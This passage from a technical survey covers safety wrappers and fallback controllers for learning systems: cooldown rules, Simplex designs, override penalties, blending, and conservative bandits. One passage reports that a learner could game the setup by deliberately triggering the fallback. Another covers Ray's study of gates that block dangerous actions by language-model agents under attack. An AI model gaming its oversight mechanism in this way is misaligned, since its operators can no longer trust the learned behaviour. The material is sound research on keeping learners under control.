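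Nesti and colleagues address the more basic requirement that the fallback must still run when the learner's software crashes, responds late or is attacked. They put the neural network in one isolated part of a chip, and the safe controller and the monitor in another. For a pendulum, they calculated the recoverable set. A rover's surroundings are hard to describe in equations, so they set limits on its speed and distance to obstacles, which is practical but gives a weaker guarantee.

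### Hard cases

Sometimes no arm is acceptable. Once the car in the example is 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, it will hit the wall whatever the wrapper does. Braking still removes 80% of the impact energy, so the wrapper should brake anyway. Hobbs and colleagues warn that in other systems, the action that leads back towards the recoverable set isn't always the one that does the least damage. Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may have to enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground, so designers need to rank the limits beforehand.

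The safe arm can also depend on conditions. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The state-based rule, still using the dry-road formula, would brake 30 metres from the wall and hit it at 12.6 metres per second. One remedy is to have several fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues certified two controllers for different bends in the path, and their decision module uses one whose certified region covers the robot's predicted state. The slower controller can recover from more states, but the faster one usually returns to the path sooner.

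A fallback action is known to be safe only in conditions that its designers anticipated. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a small drone that was learning to fly up and down near the ground when the researchers switched on a fan that its model didn't include. A fallback calculated from that model could fly the drone into the ground. Their system therefore also compares the drone's actual motion with the model's predictions, and moves the drone away from the disturbance when the two stop matching. The drone learned its task without crashing.

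A fallback that rarely runs may break without anyone noticing. If it has a 1% chance of breaking each month and engineers test it once a year, it will be broken about 6% of the time on average. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.5%. Occasional false trips also test the fallback, though at unplanned times. Auto GCAS needs upkeep too. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

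Faults that affect the learner, the trigger and the fallback together are the hardest to catch. If the car's only distance sensor reads 20 metres too far, the state-based rule brakes when the sensor reads 30 metres, but the wall is only 10 metres away. The car hits the wall at 15.5 metres per second, although all the software works as designed. A second sensor helps only if the same cause, such as fog, doesn't affect both.

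Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor that looks for missing, outdated or implausible readings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that components report "unknown" when their inputs are unreliable, so that later stages don't treat a guess as a fact. The system then needs a rule for handling an "unknown". Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery if a supporting system has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Doing nothing is reasonable there because a pilot is usually still flying, but a driverless car would need another way to stop.

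### What a designer must show

Many fallback arms in web services will never meet the third definition, and their designers should then claim only a known average under stated conditions. To call an arm safe in the third sense, a designer has to show:

1. which states are forbidden, and from which starting states the arm avoids them;
2. that the trigger acts while the system is still in one of those starting states, even after the learner's worst possible action and with the longest delay in measurements;
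3. that the real system behaves enough like the model, with a margin tested on real equipment in the worst expected conditions;
4. that the arm still works when the learner's software or a shared sensor fails, and that regular tests would reveal if it had stopped working;
5. what the system does when the arm can't prevent a violation.

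## The cooldown: its length, what is learned in it and how control returns

Every wrapper needs a rule for returning control to the learner after a trip. The cooldown should be long enough for the fault to clear, but not so long that the system stays on the fallback when the learner would choose better actions. The learner may also repeat its mistake when it returns, because the forced actions gave it no data about the arm that failed.

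### Five ways to end a cooldown

The simplest rule forces the fallback arm for a fixed number of steps. It can't get stuck, because the count runs down whatever happens. But if the fault outlasts the cooldown, the learner regains control, fails and trips the wrapper again, and this repeats until the fault ends. Engineers call such rapid switching "chattering".

Wang's BALLAST instead ends the cooldown after two successes with the fallback arm, so the cooldown never ends if that arm always fails. If the arm succeeds with probability *q*, two successes take 2/*q* attempts on average, which is about 3 for *q* = 0.7 and 20 for *q* = 0.1. Cooldowns are therefore longest when the fallback is doing worst and another arm would be most worth trying. The rule can also cause chatter, which is repeated switching between the learner and the fallback. A good fallback works during a fault, so the two successes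 come quickly and the learner regains control while the fault continues.

A probe tests the learner itself by letting it make a trial choice. Suppose a healthy learner fails 10% of the time and a faulty one 50%. If one success is enough, a probe readmits the healthy learner 90% of the time and the faulty one 50% of the time. Requiring three successes in a row lowers these figures to 73% and 12.5%, but sends the healthy learner back for another cooldown about a quarter of the time. Each probe is also a real action that can do harm. If the learner chooses a different arm for the probe, a success is not evidence that the arm that failed has recovered.

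Another option is to double the cooldown after each new trip. If a lasting fault trips the wrapper after 14 steps on average, a fixed cooldown of 20 steps leads to about 294 trips in 10,000 steps, while a cooldown that starts at 20 and doubles each time leads to only nine. However, the ninth cooldown lasts 5,120 steps, even if the fault ends just after that cooldown begins. False trips also lengthen the cooldown, so if it never shrinks again, the tenth false trip suspends a healthy learner for 10,240 steps. A doubling rule therefore needs an upper limit, and it should return to the original length after a long period without trips.

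The last option is to wait for a person to reset the wrapper. This prevents chattering and suits systems that need an inspection after every trip, but the system stays on the fallback until someone responds. Suppose a learner acts once a minute and the wrapper trips falsely every 1,110 attempts, or 18.5 hours. If operators take eight hours on average to reset the wrapper, the fallback runs 30% of the time although nothing is wrong.

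### How much of the time the fallback runs

With a fixed cooldown, the system goes through the same cycle again and again. The learner chooses for an average of *T* steps before the wrapper trips, and then the wrapper forces the fallback arm for *C* steps. If the failure rate stays the same and the failure count restarts at zero after each cooldown, the long-run share of steps spent in fallback is

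$$\frac{C}{C+T} .$$

For a trigger of three failures in a row, the run-length formula supplies *T*:

| Learner's failure rate | *T* | *C* = 5 | *C* = 20 | *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,110 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 51 | 8.9% | 28% | 66% |
| 50% | 14 | 26% | 59% | 88% |

The share of choices that the cooldown takes from the learner rises with the failure rate, as it should. But if a learner fails 30% of the time even when working normally, a 20-step cooldown needlessly takes away more than a quarter of its choices. If a fault raises the failure rate to 50%, the learner still makes 41% of the choices.

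The formula helps to choose *C*. Suppose the fallback arm fails 20% of the time, and the learner fails 10% of the time when healthy and 50% during a fault. During a fault, the wrapper reduces the overall failure rate from 50% to 32% with *C* = 20, and to 24% with *C* = 100. In healthy periods, the longer cooldown raises the failure rate from 10.2% to 10.8%. It therefore reduces total failures only if the system is faulty more than about 7% of the time. An operator who mainly wants to avoid long runs of failures may still prefer it when faults are rarer.

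### Keeping the wrapper from chattering

Wrappers that monitor a measurement, such as queue length, can switch rapidly between the learner and the fallback if they use the same threshold to take control and return it. For example, a wrapper might take over when a queue reaches 50 requests and return control as soon as it falls below 50. The fallback removes one request, the learner regains control, and its duplicate requests push the queue back to 50.

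The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds, which control engineers call hysteresis. The safeguard of Hamadanian and colleagues has a wide gap, taking over when the queue reaches 50 requests and returning control when it falls to 3. If the queue grows by 5 requests a second under the learner and shrinks by 5 a second under the fallback, the system switches about every nine seconds. The gap reduces the number of switches but doesn't fix the fault. The fallback still runs half the time, as it would with a single threshold, because that share depends only on how fast the queue grows and shrinks.

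Jäger and colleagues use a similar gap for their delivery robot. A formula combines the robot's errors in position and direction into one number, and the safe controller's certified region contains all states where this number is at most *c*. Control returns only when the number is at most α*c*, where α is a fraction that the designer chooses. Because the formula is quadratic, α = 0.25 means that the errors must shrink to half of what they would be at the edge of the region.

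Another remedy is a minimum dwell time. In earlier work on the same problem, Jäger and colleagues define it as the shortest time a system needs to settle under one controller before it can safely switch to another. Switching too fast can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. A stable controller may let an error grow briefly before reducing it, and if the system always switches while the error is growing, the error keeps building up. The dwell time should apply only to the return from the fallback, since delaying the fallback itself would defeat its purpose.

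Control can also return in stages. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) proposes this for language-model agents that call outside tools such as payment services. A router gives every tool a weight and sends each request along the path with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, its weight becomes infinite, so requests go to a backup. After a cooldown, the router sends one probe to the failed tool. If the probe succeeds, the router lowers the tool's weight over several successful calls, so that a sudden rush of requests doesn't overwhelm the tool.

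Bholani presents this part as a proposal, and the paper's tests used fixed costs. Lowering the cost step by step might not produce a gradual return, because the router always picks the lowest-cost path. If the backup costs 2 and the recovering tool's cost falls from 8 to 4 to 1, the tool gets no ordinary requests at 8 or 4 and then all of them at 1. Until then, the successful calls that lower its cost would have to come from background health checks. The router would need to split requests between the two tools to bring traffic back gradually.

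A wrapper around a learner could return control gradually by letting the learner choose on 10% of steps, then 25%, then 50%. It would have to count the learner's results separately from the fallback's. Otherwise, the fallback's successes would keep resetting the failure count, and a learner that was still faulty might never trip the wrapper.

### Why the classical Simplex design kept the baseline in charge

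In the original Simplex architecture, which pairs an unproven advanced controller with a proven baseline, control didn't return automatically. If the advanced controller proposed an action from which the baseline couldn't recover, the system disabled the advanced controller until a person re-enabled it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that the classical design treats the advanced controller as a black box and has no way to correct it. A controller that had just proposed a dangerous action would probably propose it again in the same situation, so there was little reason to give it back control. The drawback is that one bad proposal can leave a machine with its slower baseline controller for the rest of its task.

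Neural Simplex returns control automatically and retrains the controller in the meantime. It has two possible return conditions, both stricter than the condition for taking control away:

- The system simulates the learned controller for a set number of steps from the current state. Control returns if the simulation includes no action that would trigger another takeover.
- The system checks how far the current state is from the boundary where a takeover would happen. Control returns if the distance is large enough.

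Phan and colleagues applied the distance rule to a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. At top speed, the baseline takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This distance allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres as a safety margin and 0.01 metres for sensor error. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover covers the extra 0.4 metres in five steps at top speed, so another takeover can't follow immediately.

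A badly chosen return condition can only waste time. It can't cause a collision, because the takeover rule still applies after the return. Phan and colleagues found that the exact distance or number of simulated steps in the condition made little difference. A failure counter doesn't protect against a bad return in this way, because the learner has to fail several more times before the wrapper trips again.

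### What the learner knows when it returns

Suppose a greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the best average, has two arms. Arm A has succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (0.85) and the fallback arm in 14 of 20 (0.70). Conditions then change so that A always fails, while the fallback arm still succeeds 70% of the time. The wrapper trips after three failures and forces the fallback arm for 20 steps.

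If the designer discards the three failures, perhaps because data from a disturbed period seem unreliable, A's average stays at 0.85. When the learner regains control, it plays A, fails three times and trips the wrapper again. This 23-step cycle repeats forever. The forced plays can't break it, because they only confirm that the fallback arm succeeds 70% of the time.

If the learner keeps the failures, as in BALLAST, A's average is 17/23, or 0.74, when the wrapper trips. After the cooldown, the learner plays A twice more, which lowers the average to 0.68, and then switches away from A without tripping the wrapper again.

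The learner takes longer to leave A when A has a longer record. If A has 170 successes in 200 trials and the fallback arm has 140 in 200, the learner needs 43 failures before it leaves A. The wrapper prevents none of these failures, but its 14 cooldowns split them into groups of at most three. That helps a system that can tolerate scattered failures but not a long run of them.

The cooldown can also send a UCB learner, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average, back to the arm that failed. With the short record, its scores after the third failure are 1.311 for A and 1.313 for the fallback arm, so it would switch to the fallback arm even without the wrapper. If 14 of the 20 forced plays succeed, the fallback arm's average stays the same but its bonus shrinks, which lowers its score to 1.155. A's bonus grows slightly, which raises its score to 1.339. After the cooldown, the learner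 therefore plays A again, fails three times and trips the wrapper.

Without the wrapper, this learner would also have gone back to A, because UCB keeps checking uncertain arms. If the fallback arm's average stayed at 0.70, the learner would have tried A three times in the next ten steps, but never twice in a row. The cooldown makes the learner try the bad arm less often but groups the attempts into runs of three, which is the pattern the wrapper is meant to prevent.

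Forced plays give data only on the fallback arm, so the learner can't detect whether A recovers during the cooldown. SOL avoids this by occasionally trying a random speed, but such trials are acceptable only where a bad one does little harm.

A safeguard can also keep the learner from seeing the situations it most needs to learn about. Hamadanian and colleagues had this problem with video streaming. At first, they let the learner pick the video quality only when the player had plenty of video in reserve, and a simple rule took over when the reserve was low. They gradually lowered the level at which the rule took over until the learner was always in control. But early in training, the learner had no experience with low reserves, where a bad choice makes the video stall.

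They solved this by giving the learner a false reading of the reserve. Whenever it gained control, they reported a random level between zero and the true one, and calculated later readings from there. If the true reserve was 18 seconds, the reported one might be only 4. The learner could then practise handling a shortage while the viewer's video kept playing. Training this way caused much less stalling than training without a safeguard, and the final performance was just as good. The method works because the reserve follows a simple formula, which is true of few systems.

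### Penalising the learner for each intervention

Some designs give the learner a penalty whenever the fallback takes over. The aim is a learner that needs the fallback less and less.

In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested a safe fallback on ten simulated servers. For each request, the learner chose a server and how long to wait before sending a duplicate. When any queue reached 100 requests, the fallback took over, sending each request to the server with the shortest queue and sending no duplicates. It kept control until all the queues were empty.

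At each moment, the learner's penalty was the number of unfinished requests. Mao and colleagues added 500 to this penalty while the fallback was active. Without the extra 500, an untrained learner would get better results by filling a queue as quickly as possible and letting the fallback take over, because its own nearly random choices do worse than the fallback. Mao and colleagues warn that a neural network can get stuck in this behavior.

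The design also used trips as a sign that conditions had changed. If the fallback began to run again after being inactive for 500,000 actions, each trip made the learner explore more, and the extra exploration faded slowly. Exploring more after a trip, rather than less, makes sense here because the fallback limits the damage that exploration can do.

In the main test, the researchers changed the mix of request sizes, doubled the request rate, and shuffled the server speeds. After each change, the learner's old policy quickly filled a queue and triggered the fallback. While the learner adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, response times grew without limit early in training. Once the learner had adapted, its response times were about 10% lower than those of the best fixed rule under the first set of conditions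 and 11.5% lower under the third.

The penalty doesn't correct the missing data. The training method could use only the results of the learner's own choices, so Mao and colleagues had to leave out everything recorded while the fallback was in control. They note that this can waste much of the data when the fallback runs often. They also prove that avoiding unsafe states doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the best policy never enters them.

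SAILR covers the case where it does. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed this method to train a learner that stays safe after engineers remove the wrapper. Before each action, SAILR calculates

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu) .$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated risk of disaster if the system takes the learner's action *a* in situation *s* and then follows the backup policy μ. *Q*(*s*, μ) is the estimated risk if it follows the backup policy immediately. SAILR overrides the learner if *Q*(*s*, *a*) exceeds *Q*(*s*, μ) by more than a set threshold.

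For example, if the learner's action has a 6% risk and the backup has a 1% risk, the difference is 5 percentage points. If both have a 90% risk, the difference is zero and the learner stays in control, since the backup wouldn't reduce the risk. A limit on the risk itself would trigger the backup in both cases.

When SAILR overrides an action, the backup policy guides the real machine to safety, but the training data record the run as ending there with a reward of −1. This is worse than the reward of 0 for reaching an unsafe state, so the learner has a strong reason to avoid overrides.

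Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained learner is about as safe without the wrapper as the backup policy is, provided that the override threshold is zero, the risk estimates are cautious and training is nearly optimal. The learner may perform less well than the best possible policy because it never learns about the actions that SAILR blocks. If the best policy would cause an override with probability *P*, the learner can lose up to 2*P* of the maximum possible reward (10% if *P* is 5%), plus an error from imperfect training.

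In tests on two simulated robots, one that moves around a circle and one that runs, SAILR broke safety limits far less often during training than methods that treat safety as a constraint to learn. The running robot was also trained with a simple override rule that predicted only the height of one part of its body. It broke no limits during training, but was consistently unsafe once the override was removed.

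The likely reason is that the proof requires at least one permitted action in every situation where an override can happen, and the simple rule may not have left one. If SAILR blocks every action, the learner can't find out which one is right.

### Training the learner while its output is blocked

A penalty tells the learner that it went wrong but not what it should have done. Neural Simplex gets more information out of a cooldown by continuing to run the learned controller in the background. At each step, while the baseline controls the machine, the system does the following:

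1. The learned controller proposes an action, with some random variation added.
2. A simulation calculates where that action would have taken the machine in one step.
3. If the baseline couldn't recover from that state, the action gets a large penalty. Otherwise it gets the normal reward.
4. The system adds the result to its training data and updates the learned controller.

The training data also includes the proposal that caused the takeover, so the controller trains directly on its mistake. The random variation lets the controller explore without risk to the machine.

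Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times from random starting points. The baseline took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, each of which gave one training update. They then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After about 20,000 updates | After about 50,000 updates | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
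| Runs with a dangerous action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. The retraining used situations the rover met in operation, including those where it had gone wrong. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new area.

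The second test was a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline switches the pump off, because no controller can reverse an overdose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the learned controller. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the baseline, the controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The paper reports only 61 updates for this test, which is hard to reconcile with the 250 takeovers, since each should have produced at least one update.

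A separate experiment with a simulated pendulum compared two ways of learning from a blocked action. The training data contained either the safe replacement instead of the learner's dangerous proposal, or the proposal itself with a penalty. After a million training steps, the learners trained on replacements made a dangerous choice in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained on penalised proposals made no dangerous choices.

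Learners that see only corrected actions apparently never learn what to avoid. But how the action was recorded may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because a run also continued after a replacement and ended after a penalty.

The method depends on a simulation that can predict what a blocked action would have done. That is realistic for a rover over a tenth of a second. For a web service, the simulation would have to predict how long a slow server would have taken to answer, which few operators can do reliably.

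### Blending the two actions

AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, introduced in June, avoids abrupt switching except in an emergency. At each step, the machine carries out a mixture of the learner's action and the safe one:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}} .$$

The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin *m*, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

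$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1} .$$

The larger *p* is, the later the safe action gains influence. When half the margin is left, the safe action has a weight of 38% if *p* = 1 and 8% if *p* = 5. AutoSafe learns *p* along with the rest of the policy. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the safe action takes over completely, so the design still includes a hard override.

Cao and colleagues argue that hard switching deprives the learner of useful feedback. If the wrapper replaces every dangerous action with the same safe action, slightly dangerous and very dangerous proposals have the same result, so the learner can't tell which direction would be an improvement. If the wrapper instead blends the proposed action with the safe one, a small change in the proposal still changes what the machine does. Blending also reduces random exploration near the edge. When the two actions are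 weighted equally (λ = 0.5), the variance of the learner's actions falls to a quarter.

They compared AutoSafe with a Simplex wrapper that replaces actions, running each five times on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Return, hard switching | Violations | Return, AutoSafe | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood sugar | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
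| Flying a four-rotor drone | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1880.5 | 0.2 | 2015.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe earned a far higher return than hard switching on the drone, where higher returns are better. Hard switching's return was slightly higher on blood sugar, and the difference for the four-legged robot was much smaller than the variation between runs. Cao and colleagues say only that the competing wrapper replaces actions, so we can't tell from this comparison how hard switching would do with a penalty or with background training.

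In a further test, the safe controller always moved the cart back to the centre, while the learner had to hold it at the centre, 10 centimetres away or 20 centimetres away. With hard switching, learning stalled for the two distant targets. The rate of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's estimates of future reward became much less accurate. With blending, the learner relied less and less on the safe action for all three targets. AutoSafe also learned on a real cart and pole in three runs, making 50 decisions a second.

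Blending only works if there are possible actions between the two being blended. A wrapper can blend waiting times of 20 and 60 milliseconds, but it can't send a request partly to one server and partly to another. A blend of two safe actions can also be dangerous. If a car can pass an obstacle by steering left or right, it will hit the obstacle if it steers by the average of the two.

### Why old logs can misjudge a wrapper

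Operators often have months of logs from a learner that ran without a wrapper, but they can't replay these logs to count how many failures a wrapper would have prevented. From the first trip on, the wrapper would have changed the action, and this would have changed the queues, the learner's data and its later choices. In the server example, a log might show 50 failures in a row. A wrapper that switched duplicates off after the third failure might have prevented most of the rest if duplicates were keeping the queues full, or none if the servers were slow for another reason, and the log doesn't show which was the case.

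Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of this for gates that block dangerous actions by language-model agents. Ray constructs two systems that produce identical logs when no gate is present. After a gate blocks the first dangerous action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new dangerous action. No analysis of the logs recorded without a gate can show an operator which system they have.

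Ray also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate while attackers tried to mislead the agent. 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Replaying logs from the runs without a gate could have shown the 29 prevented attacks but not the 22 new ones, so the lenient gate would have looked far better than it was. Chance may account for some of the attacks in both groups if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

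Replay can work when engineers know how the system responds to each action. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) considers machines whose observed motion reveals the effect of outside disturbances. If a drone drifts further than its controls explain, for example, the difference is due to wind. Engineers can then simulate the path and costs every other controller would have had in the same wind. The paper's method uses these results to favour the controllers with the lowest total cost so far.

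A server operator could similarly record when requests arrive and how much work each one needs, and simulate the queues with and without a wrapper. This fails if users react to delays, for instance by reloading a slow page, because the wrapper then affects which requests arrive and when. In that case, the operator has to test the wrapper on live traffic, for example by switching it on for only some groups of servers.

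## Limiting total loss with a budget

A failure counter limits consecutive failures but not total failures. A learner that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds never trips a three-failure wrapper, and it can do worse than the fallback arm for as long as it runs. Conservative bandit algorithms limit how far the learner's total reward can fall below what a trusted arm would have earned. They track this shortfall and let the learner explore only while it is very likely to stay small.

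### The constraint

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website. The company depends on a steady income, so its revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the current website would have earned. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments heavily at first and could easily break that limit.

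The present website is the baseline arm, which serves both as the standard of comparison and as the fallback. If the baseline arm has an average reward of μ₀, and the arm that the learner plays at step *s* has an average reward of *mₛ*, the constraint at every step *t* is

$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 .$$

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up, which is 0.1 for the website. Because the constraint applies at every step, the learner can't lose heavily in the first week and make up for it later. The constraint uses the arms' average rewards, so a few unlucky results don't count as a violation.

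The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. Each play of the baseline arm adds αμ₀ to it, and each play of an arm that yields no reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀. With α = 0.1, 100 baseline rounds build up a budget of 10μ₀, and each zero-reward round subtracts 0.9μ₀, so the learner can play 11 of them. Its total reward after these 111 rounds is 100μ₀, just above the required 99.9μ₀. A twelfth zero-reward round would raise the requirement to 100.8μ₀ and break the constraint.

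### How the algorithm chooses an arm

The learner doesn't know the true averages of the other arms, so it can't calculate its budget exactly. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. At each step, it does the following:

1. It proposes the arm with the highest UCB score.
2. It estimates the total reward if it plays that arm. Each baseline round counts as μ₀. Every other round, including the proposed one, counts as the lower end of the confidence interval for the arm played, or zero if that is negative.
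3. If the total is at least (1 − α)μ₀*t*, it plays the proposed arm.
4. Otherwise it plays the baseline arm, which adds to the budget.

There is no cooldown, because the algorithm repeats the check at every step.

This means that trying a new arm uses up much of the budget at first, but a good arm later restores it. In the server example, suppose the baseline arm is the long wait, which is known to succeed 70% of the time, and the only other arm is the medium wait, which succeeds 80% of the time. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.63 successes per request. The following figures use the simpler of the paper's two formulas for the intervals, with a 5% chance of error, and assume that the medium wait's observed success rate is always exactly 80%.

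For about the first 45 trials, the interval is so wide that the medium wait counts as zero. Each of these trials adds 0.63 to the shortfall, and it takes nine baseline requests to offset that. As the interval narrows, the estimate rises for all the earlier trials too. The shortfall peaks after about 480 trials at about 62 successes, and covering it takes about 890 baseline requests in total. After that, each trial reduces the shortfall, and the learner never needs the baseline arm again.

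If the medium wait were much worse than the long one, the learner would drop it once the upper end of the medium wait's interval fell below 0.7. In both cases the learner needs only a limited number of trials to decide, so the total loss from acting safely eventually stops growing.

### What the safety requirement costs

Let Δᵢ be the gap in average reward between the best arm and arm *i*, Δ₀ the same gap for the baseline arm, and *K* the number of other arms. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm meets the constraint at every step and its regret after *n* steps is at most

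$$\sum_{i}\left(\Delta_i+\frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\right) + \frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(2K+2+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{6L}{D_i}\right) .$$

Here *Dᵢ* is the larger of Δᵢ and Δ₀ − Δᵢ, and the first sum leaves out the baseline arm and any arm with a gap of zero. *L* comes from the width of the confidence intervals and grows very slowly with *n*.

The first sum is the loss UCB ordinarily incurs while learning, and the rest is the extra loss from the safety rule. Each forced baseline round loses Δ₀, and the number of such rounds is inversely proportional to αμ₀, the amount each one adds to the budget. Halving α therefore doubles the extra loss in the bound. If the baseline arm is the best one, Δ₀ is zero and so is the extra loss.

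For the least favourable set of arms, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0} .$$

Only the first part grows quickly with *n*. A simpler method would play the baseline arm at the start until the budget covered the worst loss learning could cause. Wu and colleagues show that this method's worst-case guarantee multiplies the whole loss from learning by 1/(αμ₀), about 14 in the server example, instead of adding a separate amount.

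They also prove a lower bound. For long enough runs, any algorithm that meets the constraint on average must, for some set of arms, have an expected regret of at least about

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\} .$$

In the worst case, then, no algorithm can beat Conservative UCB by more than constants and the factor *L*. The proof uses the constraint only in the final round, so checking it only at the end wouldn't improve the worst-case guarantee. In the paper's simulations, though, an algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end had much lower regret because it could explore early, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

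The upper bound shows how losses change with α, but it estimates their size poorly. One of the paper's test problems has a baseline arm with an average reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 6,500 even with the tighter interval formula, although no learner could lose more than 2,000 in that many steps.

### Contexts, unknown baselines and tighter estimates

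Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to learners that see features of the situation, as LinUCB does. Such a learner is uncertain about the features' weights, so it plays the proposed action only if the constraint would hold for every set of weights consistent with the data. They prove that the number of baseline rounds has a fixed upper limit however long the system runs, so the extra loss from enforcing the constraint no longer grows with time. In their simulations, an ordinary linear learner often broke the constraint during the first 1,000 rounds, and the conservative version never did.

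Both papers also cover a baseline arm whose average reward is unknown. The learner estimates that average from data and compares totals cautiously, using a low estimate of its own total reward and a high estimate of what the baseline would have earned. In Wu and colleagues' bound, this only changes the 6 in the last term to a 7.

In practice, these methods can use the baseline more than the constraint requires. In the server example, the medium wait is better than the baseline arm, so a learner given its true average would need none of the 890 baseline requests. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in a simulation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. When they let the algorithm check the constraint exactly, its regret was almost as low as that of ordinary UCB, so most of the extra regret came from the pessimistic estimate and not from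 the constraint.

Garcelon and colleagues made two changes to the older method, which adds up a separate low estimate for each arm, as if the learner had been lucky with all of them at once. First, they add up the rewards received and subtract a single allowance for luck. Second, when the top-scoring arm fails the check, the learner looks for the most promising arm that passes before it resorts to the baseline.

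In a test with ten arms, a million steps and α = 0.05, the first change alone reduced regret by 43%, the second alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. These figures come from the problem, out of 70, where the combined method had its smallest advantage.

Garcelon and colleagues also relax the constraint to apply only at regular checkpoints, for example every few days. Between checkpoints the learner may fall below the limit, as long as playing the baseline arm until the next checkpoint would bring it back. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the regret bound no longer has an extra term for the safety constraint.

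### A limit on every step, or on the rewards received

A cumulative constraint lets the learner save up a budget and then use it on a series of bad choices. That would be unacceptable in a clinical trial, where good results for earlier patients don't make up for harming the next one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) therefore requires the expected reward of every action to stay above a threshold.

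The learner can't carry unused budget into later rounds under this rule, so it explores by changing the baseline action slightly. It might give a patient 95% of the usual mixture of treatments and 5% of a random one. As it learns, it can safely move further from the baseline. Like AutoSafe's blending, this works only if the learner can take actions between the baseline and the alternative.

In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) showed that the number of baseline plays needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's limit grew with its square root. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extended the every-step constraint to networks of agents, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) extended it to several related tasks.

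Even this constraint doesn't prevent runs of failures, because it concerns average rewards. In the server example, an arm that succeeds 63% of the time would satisfy it at every step but still fail three times in a row about once every 30 attempts.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the cumulative constraint to the rewards the learner has actually received. Its algorithm tries another arm only if the total reward would still meet the constraint even if that trial earned nothing. This check needs no confidence intervals, and the constraint holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

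A success also counts in full as soon as it happens. In the server example, if each baseline request counts as exactly 0.7, the learner makes nine baseline requests before first trying the medium wait, and fewer than 20 in total on average, compared with about 890 under Conservative UCB.

The certainty depends on a baseline arm whose reward is constant or always lies within a known range above zero. A bank deposit has this property, but the long wait doesn't because each request either succeeds or fails. Counting each request as 0.7 is right on average, but a series of failures during fallback could still take the real total below the limit.

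*SHPRR* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the learner is compared with the baseline but can't play it. The learner can then rebuild its budget only by playing arms that do better than the baseline.

### Systems with states

These methods rely on the baseline arm adding to the budget whenever the learner plays it. This may not happen in a system whose condition depends on earlier actions, because the value of the fallback then depends on where it starts, as with recoverable states. For example, if a learner has let a warehouse run out of stock, the usual ordering policy will earn less for a while than if it had been used from the start.

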